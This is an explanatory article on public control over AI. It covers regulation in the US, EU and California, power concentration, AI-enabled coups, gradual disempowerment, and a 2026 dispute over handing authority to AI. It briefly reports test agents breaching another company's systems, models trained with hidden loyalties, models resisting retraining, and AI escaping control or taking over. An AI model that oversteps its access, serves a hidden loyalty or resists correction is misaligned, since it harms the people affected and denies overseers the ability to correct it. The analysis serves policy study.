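# Democratic accountability and public control over AI as a policy priority

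## What public control over AI means and which concerns compete with it

Public control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of citizens, directly or through elected bodies, courts and regulators, to set and change the terms on which companies and governments build and use AI. It became a policy question in the 2020s because a few companies and officials make most of the decisions about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Three American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have a clear lead, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* from the Center for American Progress.

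The case for public control starts from an old democratic principle. In *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor*, Vallor (2023) told a US Senate committee that free peoples should not live under powers that shape their basic liberties, that they have no say over, and that do not answer to them. In *Democracy should have the keys*, Kornbluh (2026), a former head of the US government's National AI Office, asks who holds power in an AI economy and to whom they answer. The dispute is mostly about priority, since many people accept the principle but worry more about AI-assisted weapons, AI systems that escape their makers' control, or losing a race with China.

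### Accountability, and the release of a model

Democratic accountability means that those who hold power must explain their decisions to the public or its representatives, who can correct or remove them. Much of the literature builds on the definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about the European Union. Under this definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a particular forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences can be fines, a forced resignation, ruinous publicity or a veto over the decision itself. An actor is accountable if such consequences are possible, even if nobody imposes them.

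Publishing information is not enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine it. Consulting the public is not enough either, because consultation happens before a decision and does not involve judging it afterwards. Public control is broader than accountability because it also includes writing the rules. A legislature that passes a strict AI law but never checks on it has some formal control and very little accountability.

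When a company releases a frontier model, the actors are the executives who decide to release it, and the nearest forum is the company's own board. The voluntary accord between President Trump and six AI firms relies partly on such boards, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but a board is not the public. Workers, users and campaigners can also demand reasons. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) treats these demands from below as a way of seeking accountability, and notes that those in charge may comply, negotiate, deflect or refuse. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) asks whether the AI system itself is accountable, and answers that in too many cases people cannot question it, let alone sanction it.

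Outsiders need legal backing to insist on an answer, and how much they have depends heavily on where they live. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets frontier developers design their own risk practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices and lets state bodies verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones leave people exposed. It argues that a first law should therefore produce evidence for the next. SB 53 does not include a general power to stop a model. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced an expert group's recommendations, not yet law, that would add an emergency shutdown authority, standards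 set by the state, and independent testing.

The European Union has gone further. The European Commission says that since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, with fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. Independent evaluators working for the Office can see source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Office prefers to begin with informal compliance talks, so it mostly holds these powers in reserve, but the possibility of using them is enough to meet Bovens's definition of accountability.

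The American federal arrangement is harder to classify. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary framework in June 2026. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners", which officials help to choose. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models the framework covers. The order does not authorise a licensing requirement and, like most executive orders, gives citizens no right they can enforce in court. On paper, then, developers can decline officials' requests for access, and the public does not see the requests or the responses.

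### Three ways to lose control

People use the phrase "loss of control" for at least three different events, and arguments about priorities often slide between them.

Most AI safety writing on loss of control is about control passing to AI systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this writing and finds that authors usually mean a failure to constrain the AI itself and rarely define control. The paper proposes defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, control is always relative to somebody, so the same event can leave one group in control and another without it.

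In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), former US regulators Tom Wheeler and Bill Baer argue that public debate focuses too much on machines escaping human control, when a handful of executives already make the consequential choices and answer chiefly to themselves and their shareholders. In their view, the public has lost control to companies, even if the AI does exactly what its owner wants.

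Control can also pass to officials who escape oversight, and an attempt to remedy one loss of control can worsen another. The clearest example so far is from June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for everyone (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic said the government was concerned about "jailbreaking", meaning ways around a model's safety controls, and that the weaknesses in question were minor and common to other models. Outsiders could not judge this because the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Access returned about two weeks later, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote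 that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune 2026). In the meantime, OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to a preview at the government's request. The federal framework was still secret in mid-October, so even which models it covers was unclear (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

Under Bovens's test, Anthropic was accountable to officials, who could stop it and did. The officials were accountable to hardly anyone, because they stated no reasons that courts, Congress or voters could examine. The restriction was a step against misuse, but it also shifted discretion from the company to the executive. The Center for American Progress, a firm critic of the administration, concedes that the restriction may have been legitimate but objects to a power without disclosure, judicial review or a congressional override. It imagines officials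 giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. The think tank offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but nothing in the public rules would reveal it.

Leaving release decisions to developers limits officials' power but returns the decision to a few executives. Publishing a model's trained parameters, which makes it "open-weight" and lets others run and change it, takes the decision away from both groups, but nobody can then recall the copies, even if the model behaves badly. California's proposed shutdown authority raises the same question as the Commerce Department's order. It would give the public a means of control if a court could review a shutdown order and the state had to give reasons for it; otherwise, it would give that control to the governor.

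### Power concentration is more than a large market share

Power concentration here means that AI gives a small group a growing share of economic, political or military power. Most of the alarm is about an extreme form of it. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. Their definition of extreme power concentration has three components, all of which must hold.

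1. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire the power. They may have models or chips that others lack, or they may combine ordinary AI with something else, such as a government's security services.
2. The group uses that power to disempower a majority of people severely, whether politically, economically, by force, or through control of what people know and believe.
3. The result becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers who could withhold their cooperation; AI that replaces those people removes the check.

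This outcome could come about suddenly, through a power grab, or slowly, through gradual disempowerment. In a power grab, a person or small group seizes control of a government or other institution outside its lawful procedures. In gradual disempowerment, humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the people these depend on. Nobody has to plan gradual disempowerment, so it counts as this outcome only when some small group ends up holding the power that everyone else has lost.

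Ordinary market concentration is different, and much easier to measure. Competition authorities commonly use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026. That share alone contributes 83², or 6,889 points, out of a maximum of 10,000, far above the 1,800-point threshold for a "highly concentrated" market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. Yet Nvidia's customers can still vote, sue, strike and look for another supplier, and a competition authority can still act against the company. The figure is relevant only to the first of the three components.

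Conversely, a government could buy AI from five competing suppliers and use it to put down all opposition without any breach of antitrust law in the market. The third component of the definition, irreversibility, is hard to apply because nobody can confirm that an arrangement is irreversible until people have tried to reverse it and failed. Present evidence will therefore always be more useful for judging who is gaining power than whether they could keep it.

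### The rival concerns

Seven other aims compete with public control to be a top priority in AI policy. Two of them, national competition and growth, concern benefits that people fear losing as much as they concern harms.

- Catastrophic misuse is the use of AI by people to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks.
- Misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend; OpenAI described as a "warning shot" an incident in which agents it was testing breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).
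- Competition with China was the loudest public objection to a draft of the June executive order, and the president signed a version that cut the government's access window from 90 days to 30, as Lawfare recounts.
- Growth and innovation come first for those who, like President Trump in the opening of that order, credit America's lead to its refusal to burden developers with regulation.
- Jobs matter to democracy as well as to incomes, because people without economic agency have less political agency, a point that came up in the interviews behind Shevin, Born and Kirby (2026), in *AI and Democracy*.
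- Other present harms include the false arrests, discriminatory automated decisions and fraud that Vallor described to the Senate.
- Energy covers the electricity that data centres consume and their effects on the places that host them.

### What it means to rank a concern

A common method of ranking problems, which effective altruists popularised for directing donations and careers, uses three criteria. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how far extra effort would go towards solving it. Neglectedness is how little effort it receives already. They fit together as a product:

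good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three factors are scale, tractability and neglectedness. When they are multiplied in that order, the middle terms cancel. Neglectedness matters because an extra $1 million increases the resources of a $10 million field by 10%, but those of a $1 billion field by 0.1%.

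How public control over AI rates as a priority depends heavily on how broadly one defines it. Stead and Hobbs call extreme power concentration "important and neglected", since few organisations work on it. AI regulation in general is not neglected, as policymakers in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington are all working on it in 2026. Combining the scale of the extreme scenario with the tractability of an ordinary disclosure law gives an inflated score that applies to neither problem.

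The formula also treats each concern as if it stood alone, but some compete. Crowding out happens when one concern loses attention or support because another gains it. Vallor alleged a case of this in 2023, saying that several AI companies had cut their ethics teams, then rebranded the work as "AI safety" and sought public and philanthropic money to study future models. Her testimony shows that the resentment is real, but not whether one concern lost attention or support to the other. Laws can force a choice more directly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 Senate draft that would put a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, which is known as pre-emption. Someone who ranks misuse first might gladly accept that bargain, while someone who ranks public control first would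 want to know how federal officials would answer for their decisions before giving up state laws.

Other measures serve several concerns at once. California's recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting most safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, Newsweek reported. A prompt report helps a regulator catch a misaligned agent or a criminal user, and it gives legislators a specific incident to ask the company about. Supporters of such a measure need not agree on which concern ranks first. Shevin and colleagues, who drew on 40 interviews, relay advice that funders should organise around shared solutions and argue less about which harm is worse. The advice is sensible, but it comes from a sympathetic sample, with no representatives of venture capital or of the "accelerationist" camp, which wants AI to advance as fast as possible, and only a few people aligned with the administration.

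### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence can settle how high public control should rank among AI policy priorities. Theoretical arguments can show that a route from AI to lost public power is coherent, but not how likely it is. History and economics can test the premise of many of those arguments, that governments answer to citizens because they need them, but only in societies where human labour and soldiers were indispensable. Surveys record what experts and the public fear and want, which is better evidence of what voters would support than of what will happen. Experiments are the best way to find out whether concern for one risk crowds out another, or whether AI can change political opinions, though their settings are small and artificial. Observational data can track market shares, lobbying money and company disclosures over time without proving what caused them. Case reports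 show how companies and governments behaved when real power was at stake, but over-represent the disputes that became public. Trials of direct public say over AI can show whether ordinary citizens reach workable decisions, but not whether a company or government will obey them.

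## Theoretical arguments that AI could take power away from the public

There are four theoretical arguments that more capable AI could leave the public with less power. The first is that someone could use AI to seize power deliberately. The second is that the public could lose power gradually without anyone planning it. The third is that citizens could become unable to judge what powerful people are doing. The fourth is that people are wronged by living under unaccountable power, even when it does no harm. These arguments rest on different premises, so someone can reject one and accept the others.

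### Seizing power with few accomplices

Nobody takes over a country alone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could weaken this old protection. In outline:

1. To seize power, or to keep it unlawfully, a leader needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and technical staff.
2. Some of those people may refuse, and a leader who expects refusals is less likely to try.
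3. AI systems will become able to do the work of enough of them.
4. A small group could get those systems to serve it, whatever the law says.
5. A small group could therefore seize power with few human accomplices.

A simplified calculation shows why the number of accomplices matters. Suppose that each person a plot needs has a 1% chance of refusing, independently of the others. With 1,000 participants, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. With 20 participants, it is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Real refusals are not independent, since soldiers watch what other soldiers do, and a plot can survive a defector or two. Even so, the protection that comes from people refusing shrinks quickly as a plot needs fewer participants.

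Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could come to serve a small group. The heads of a government or company could deploy systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone with influence over a model's training could give it a hidden loyalty. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. They propose a safeguard against each. Developers would train models to refuse to help anyone take power unlawfully, independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties, and several parties would have access to the most capable systems.

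An AI model that refuses unlawful orders provides the same safeguard as a soldier who refuses them, but only as long as nobody can retrain it to comply. Making models resist retraining would conflict with other safety work, because developers want models to accept correction, and a misaligned AI that resisted it would be dangerous. But if a model accepts every correction, the people who correct it can also train it to follow unlawful orders, so somebody outside that group has to be able to check what they are doing.

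The most doubtful premise is that AI can do the work of enough people. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a truly "post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, rulers will still depend on staff who can leak, stall or resign. The coup argument can still hold, because it only requires the remaining staff to be few enough for a leader to choose them for loyalty. It would be weaker if the jobs hardest to automate were those whose holders can stop a coup, such as commanding troops.

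Critics also object that AI capabilities may stay spread among rivals, so that no group has systems the others cannot match. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) want to protect this spread by distributing data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and by giving many parties access to frontier AI. But they argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead would be equal to five years of progress at the normal pace, so a small lead could become decisive.

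Rival companies in one country also answer to the same government. In June 2026, American officials held back models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so competition did not limit the officials' power. Wider access also has a drawback for anyone whose top concern is catastrophic misuse, since each additional person or group with a dangerous capability is another possible attacker.

### Losing influence without a coup

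Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of power that needs no plot and no disobedient AI. Their argument has six claims, which reduce to five steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
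3. AI that replaces human labour and thought weakens both kinds of influence, and pursues whatever harmful incentives already exist more effectively than people did.
4. The three systems affect one another, so a failure in one spreads.
5. If they all drift together, people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

The paper illustrates the second step with a cup of coffee. Farmers, logistics workers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, and the customer can pay because somebody wants the customer's work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. States similarly depend on taxpayers' earnings, on soldiers and police, who might refuse an order, and on officials, who use some judgement in applying the law. Even a dictator has to staff the security services. Culture has depended on people too, because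 an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them.

The natural reply is that these systems check one another: states regulate markets, and public opinion restrains states. Kulveit and colleagues think that the same connections can carry the damage. One way round the loop is:

1. Competition pushes companies to replace workers with AI, and income moves from wages to whoever owns the AI.
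2. The owners spend some of that income on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and they win policies that favour further replacement.
3. The state collects more of its revenue from AI profits and less from citizens' pay, so it loses less by neglecting them. With AI in the police and the civil service, it also needs less of their cooperation.
4. Citizens ask the state to share out the new wealth. If it agrees, they have an income, but they now depend on the state for it.
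5. AI supplies more of the news, entertainment and companionship through which people form their views. Organising against any of this becomes harder, and companies meet less resistance when they replace the workers who remain.

Redistribution is a common answer to job losses. Kulveit and colleagues do not deny that it would help people materially, but they worry that it makes the state, rather than the economy, responsible for protecting people just when the state has fewer reasons to listen to them. Asking the government to police AI-made culture has the same drawback, because it gives officials more say over what citizens see.

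In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today while their share of influence shrinks. The paper compares this with Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which are more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because they cannot afford to compete with AI-run activity for land, energy and raw materials.

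How worrying these arguments are depends mainly on how much governments behave well because they need their citizens, and how much because of votes, courts and habit. The paper's main example is the "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar revenue and can therefore ignore its people. Pensioners are a counterexample, since they do little paid work and many democracies treat them generously because they vote. The counterexample is imperfect because pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and most were once such workers. But it does suggest that voting gives people some power even when the state doesn't need their work.

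Kulveit and colleagues also assume that those who resist replacing people with AI will lose out to those who replace them. That is plausible for companies in a competitive market. But courts have no rivals that could put them out of business, so the pressure to automate judges would have to come from somewhere else, such as military or economic competition between countries.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that extensive delegation to AI does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss is permanent only when no realistic way back remains. Concentration of power alone does not establish permanence either, for the same reason. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a gradual loss of power also erodes the means of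 reversing it, since a public without economic or political leverage cannot make anyone reopen the question. Their reply is coherent, but it is a prediction about institutions that have not yet failed, and their paper gives no probability for it.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has a more empirical objection. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people who expected AI to displace humans would have predicted far more joblessness and disempowerment by now, given what AI can already do. This is a fair objection to anyone who forecast a date, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues. In their simplified model of automation, wages rise at first and later collapse, before automation is complete. This also makes their theory hard to refute early. They propose measuring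 the shift from humans to AI directly, for example through AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

Ball concedes that he could be wrong. He says that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" may have to be abandoned.

### Depending on AI to know what is happening

Citizens can resist a loss of power only if they notice it. The argument from epistemic dependence, meaning dependence on others for what one knows, says that AI could take that ability away:

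1. To hold the powerful to account, citizens need a rough understanding of what the powerful are doing.
2. Citizens will increasingly get that understanding from AI systems.
3. A few companies or officials decide how those systems behave.
4. Citizens cannot check the answers without relying on the same systems.
5. Those few could therefore weaken citizens' ability to notice and resist a loss of power.

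One argument is that the public could lose power to AI without anyone intending harm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve event in July 2025 that people might come to rely on AI they cannot understand, and that society could "veer off in a sort of strange direction" without malevolence from anyone (The Washington Times, 2025). The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years people will "have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates two processes that such warnings tend to combine. In "epistemic erosion", AI-generated content makes truth harder to tell from fiction. In "enfeeblement", people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. One process could affect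 a voter severely even if the other had only a mild effect.

For now, citizens can put the same question to rival AI systems, so the claim that they cannot check the answers is too strong. People have always relied on newspapers and experts whose work they could not verify, and they coped partly by comparing sources. Unlike a newspaper, though, an AI assistant answers each person privately, so nobody sees what everyone else has heard, and a slant is harder to spot than one on a front page.

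Comparing rival AI models also fails to reveal a slant that they share. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (Ceresa and Ceresa, 2026) examined three open-weight models from Meta and Mistral for a shared slant. It measured how strongly patterns of internal activity associated with particular concepts appeared when a model processed everyday judgement calls with no framing. On an older Llama model, honesty scored 0.707, while "civic role", the idea of a person as the holder of a public position, scored −0.047. On a newer Llama, honesty rose to 0.905 but the civic scores did not improve, and the Mistral model had the same gap. All three defaulted to treating people as independent individuals.

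The models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the researchers chose which concepts counted as civic. The study measured what goes on inside models, so it does not show whether users pick up the outlook. Experiments on persuasion test that more directly. The study is relevant here because it shows that different companies can produce the same bias without coordinating.

AI could also help citizens understand more. MacAskill and Moorhouse list improving society's collective reasoning among the opportunities AI offers, and they want people to start building tools for that purpose now. An AI adviser that accurately explained a 2,000-page budget would help any voter, though much would depend on who could inspect and correct it.

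### Power that is wrong even when kind

The arguments so far predict harm. In the republican tradition of political theory, which has nothing to do with the American party, unaccountable power is already an injury. Republicans define freedom as the absence of domination. A person is dominated if someone else can interfere in their life at will, even if that someone never does. The usual illustration is a slave with a kind master, who may live comfortably but only for as long as the master's mood lasts. *Digital Domination* (2025) traces how writers have extended the idea as new forms of power appeared. Early feminists such as Mary Wollstonecraft, for example, turned the critique of arbitrary political power against the power of men over women. Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

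1. It wrongs people to subject them to power over important parts of their lives that they can neither contest nor control, however well its holders use it.
2. AI systems give their owners and operators this kind of power.
3. The people affected have no adequate means of contesting or controlling it.
4. AI therefore wrongs people now, whether or not anything worse follows.

The philosopher Seth Lazar has done most to spell out the second premise. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) uses that term for automated systems through which some people exercise power over others by determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. He does not think all such power is bad. To justify it, one has to show what it is for, how its holders use it, and whether they are the right people to hold it. A company that ranks news stories fairly and for good reasons passes only the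 first of these tests if it decides in secret and without authorisation. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) extends the analysis to the platforms that sit between people and shape how they deal with one another, which he regards as a form of government.

A critic can reject the first premise by arguing that if an unaccountable system makes better decisions and saves more lives, people who cannot point to any harm from it have no complaint. Republican political theorists answer that people who depend on someone's goodwill have to keep earning it, so they flatter that person and censor themselves even when nobody threatens them. This answer is persuasive for an employer or a police force. It is weaker for a service that users can easily leave, but becomes stronger as leaving gets harder.

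*Digital Domination* cites a counterargument from Sparks and Jayaram (2022), that government by algorithm may protect republican liberty better than human rule does. A fixed rule can keep a benefits officer's dislike of someone from affecting the decision. But whoever writes the rule can change it, so the arbitrary power moves from thousands of officials to a few designers. Whether citizens gain depends on whether they can challenge those designers and so hold them accountable in Bovens's sense.

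The domination argument has a practical advantage over the others because it does not require a forecast. But it gives no measure of how bad domination is, so policymakers cannot use it to judge how much accountability is worth giving up to prevent a pandemic.

### Can law and elections keep up?

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, rejects the idea that democracies may adapt to AI as they did to railways, broadcasting and nuclear weapons. He argues that autonomous AI is becoming "a-legal", meaning neither legal nor illegal, because it is not a legal person, has no intentions in the legal sense, and does not respond to sanctions. His example is AI agents that run on blockchains and control their own money and computing power.

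This understates what the law can do. A court cannot punish a program, but it can fine the company that released it or order a data centre to switch it off, just as it can hold owners responsible for dangerous animals. The European Union, for example, can make a developer withdraw a model. Veitch is right that the law would be harder to enforce when an agent has no identifiable operator.

The speed of change is a better reason to doubt that elections would keep the public in control. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. At that pace, a legislature with a four-year term would face 40 years of technological change between elections. This scenario depends on AI replacing human researchers, and it may not happen.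 If it does, voters could still remove a government, but only long after the decisions they objected to. That is a reason to write the rules early, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some agreements, such as those to share power, are feasible only before the acceleration begins.

Another objection is that democracies had trouble controlling private economic power long before AI, so AI may not be the cause. Veitch himself supplies much of the evidence. Drawing on Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, he notes that large companies move easily across borders while regulators are confined to their own jurisdictions, that trade-secret law shields companies from scrutiny, and that governments buy from the companies they are supposed to regulate. Ceresa and Ceresa likewise think that AI amplifies a decline in democratic institutions that it did not cause.

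If this objection is right, the threat is no smaller, but it calls for different remedies. Rules on lobbying, trade secrets and public procurement would partly address it, while a law that covered only frontier models would not. The objection is also a reason to expect less from public control over AI, since the same weak institutions would have to exercise it.

### The November 2026 dispute over ceding decisions to AI

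In late 2026 AI executives began to argue in public about whether people should hand power to AI on purpose. On 11 November the essayist Ruxandra Teslo published *Handing over humanity* (2026), an account of conversations in San Francisco. A man building AI at one of the large companies told her that rule by a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, was "not my preferred outcome" but he could see no other option. A week later Ball published his Harvard lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), stating that the views were his own and not OpenAI's. In the lecture he said that the industry's consensus rests on "the intuition that it is inevitable" rather than on agreement that it is good.

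The dispute became news on 25 November, when Axios published Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, the article said some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reportedly reasoned that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. The article also quoted a slide from several years ago, revealed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

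Executives at two of Anthropic's rivals argued that people should stay in control. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic, but a spokesperson for the company replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

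Amodei answered the same day, writing that it was "absurd to suggest" he wanted people to surrender their free will and that gains in efficiency or security would not justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He said AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro reported. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Altman had used the same phrase about a gradual handover earlier that month.

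Amodei distinguished governing from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thinks more AI autonomy is often desirable. He accepted that some uses of AI may have to slow down or stop, to limit job losses or to keep AI from building its successors with too little supervision. He also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He says they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans.

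The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. In February he had said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". But he had also said that there are "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions than AI would.

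Readers of this record disagree about Amodei's views. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls the Axios framing uncharitable at best and finds the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He also doubts that the company fully approved the slide, which he dates to 2023.

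It is uncertain how common the view is inside Anthropic, because Axios relied on anonymous sources, though it stands by its report. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, but she had been in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote. Both sides also have commercial motives, since Anthropic had listed its shares the week before and the critics quoted run or work for its competitors.

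Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but the two overlap. An AI that decides which patients get scarce treatment is completing a task and exercising power over people. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which companies and agencies automate one task after another, each for a good reason, until elected officials approve choices they can no longer understand. Nobody ever decides to hand over government, so a promise never to let AI govern would not stop the process, though limits on the pace of automation might.

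The "human control" in these slogans can also mean control by a company's executives. Amodei's appeal to democratic processes and Altman's call at the United Nations for international oversight at least involve institutions outside the companies. Mowshowitz doubts that any of them has a workable alternative to handing control to AI. He writes that every proposal he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in charge by using AI to monitor other AI, comes close to agreeing. According to Mowshowitz, Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the present path and does not know how to set the cap on the rate of progress that his own plan would need.

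## Arguments over whether public control should come before other aims

### The 80,000 Hours assessment

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* makes the fullest case for treating the loss of public power as one of the top priorities. The organisation, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, counts extreme power concentration through AI among the world's most pressing problems, based on its scale, neglectedness and tractability.

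The problem is large in scale because almost everyone would lose their say over decisions that shape their lives, and the loss could last a very long time. A government run by AI, for example, could go on pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator had died. The problem also appears neglected, since 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on it. In September 2025 it knew of one public grant programme, worth $4 million, so another $1 million would have increased the public funding it could find by a quarter. Tractability is the weakest part of the case, because so few people have tried anything that nobody knows what works. Some measures look promising, such as auditing models for hidden loyalties, tightening security inside AI companies to prevent tampering with training, and giving Congress access to the most capable systems.

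Even if all of this is right, it does not follow that governments should put public control first. 80,000 Hours ranks a takeover by AI itself as a higher priority than power concentration. It also advises most people to bear power concentration in mind but not to work on it directly yet, because there are few jobs in the area and clumsy efforts could do harm. Its ranking is about where one more person's career would do the most good, whereas a legislature can work on neglected and crowded problems at the same time. A government, unlike a job-seeker, is also one of the bodies that might end up with too much power.

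A main objection to its own view, according to 80,000 Hours, is that concentrating power might make AI safer. A sole developer would have less reason to skimp on safety because it would have no competitors. If one country held all the power, there could be no great-power war, and if only one group had dangerous capabilities, fewer people could make a bioweapon. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation, treaties and technical work could reduce the same risks, and that the struggle to become the sole developer could be more dangerous than the competition it ended. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to reach a monopoly by winning a race, but a weaker one to someone who would get there by international agreement.

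Another objection is that efforts to prevent concentration could backfire. Publicity might give ambitious people ideas, or persuade them to grab power before somebody else does. A measure can also shift power without dispersing it. Closer government oversight, for example, makes a takeover by a company harder but a takeover by officials easier. The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 make this more than a theoretical worry. 80,000 Hours gives less weight to the objection that life under concentrated power might be comfortable, with great wealth for everyone and rulers too secure to need repression. A republican would add that people whose comfort depends on a ruler's goodwill are still dominated.

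The remaining objections are that power may stay distributed without any special effort, or that the forces concentrating it may be too strong to stop. Both lower the value of working on the problem. If someone gives a 50% chance that power stays distributed whatever anyone does, and a 30% chance that nothing could keep it distributed, work on the problem could change the outcome in only the remaining 20% of cases. 80,000 Hours gives no such figures and says only that extreme concentration is likely enough to be very concerning and far from guaranteed.

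### Power and accountability first

The AI Now Institute, an American research and advocacy group, sees power as the cause of most of the other concerns about AI, so it does not rank power against them. In 2025 it called the dispute over AI "a fight about power, not progress". It thinks the best-known warnings, about technical bias and human extinction, are too remote from most people's lives to build a political movement around. It would rather campaign on data centres and on companies that use personal data to set prices and wages.

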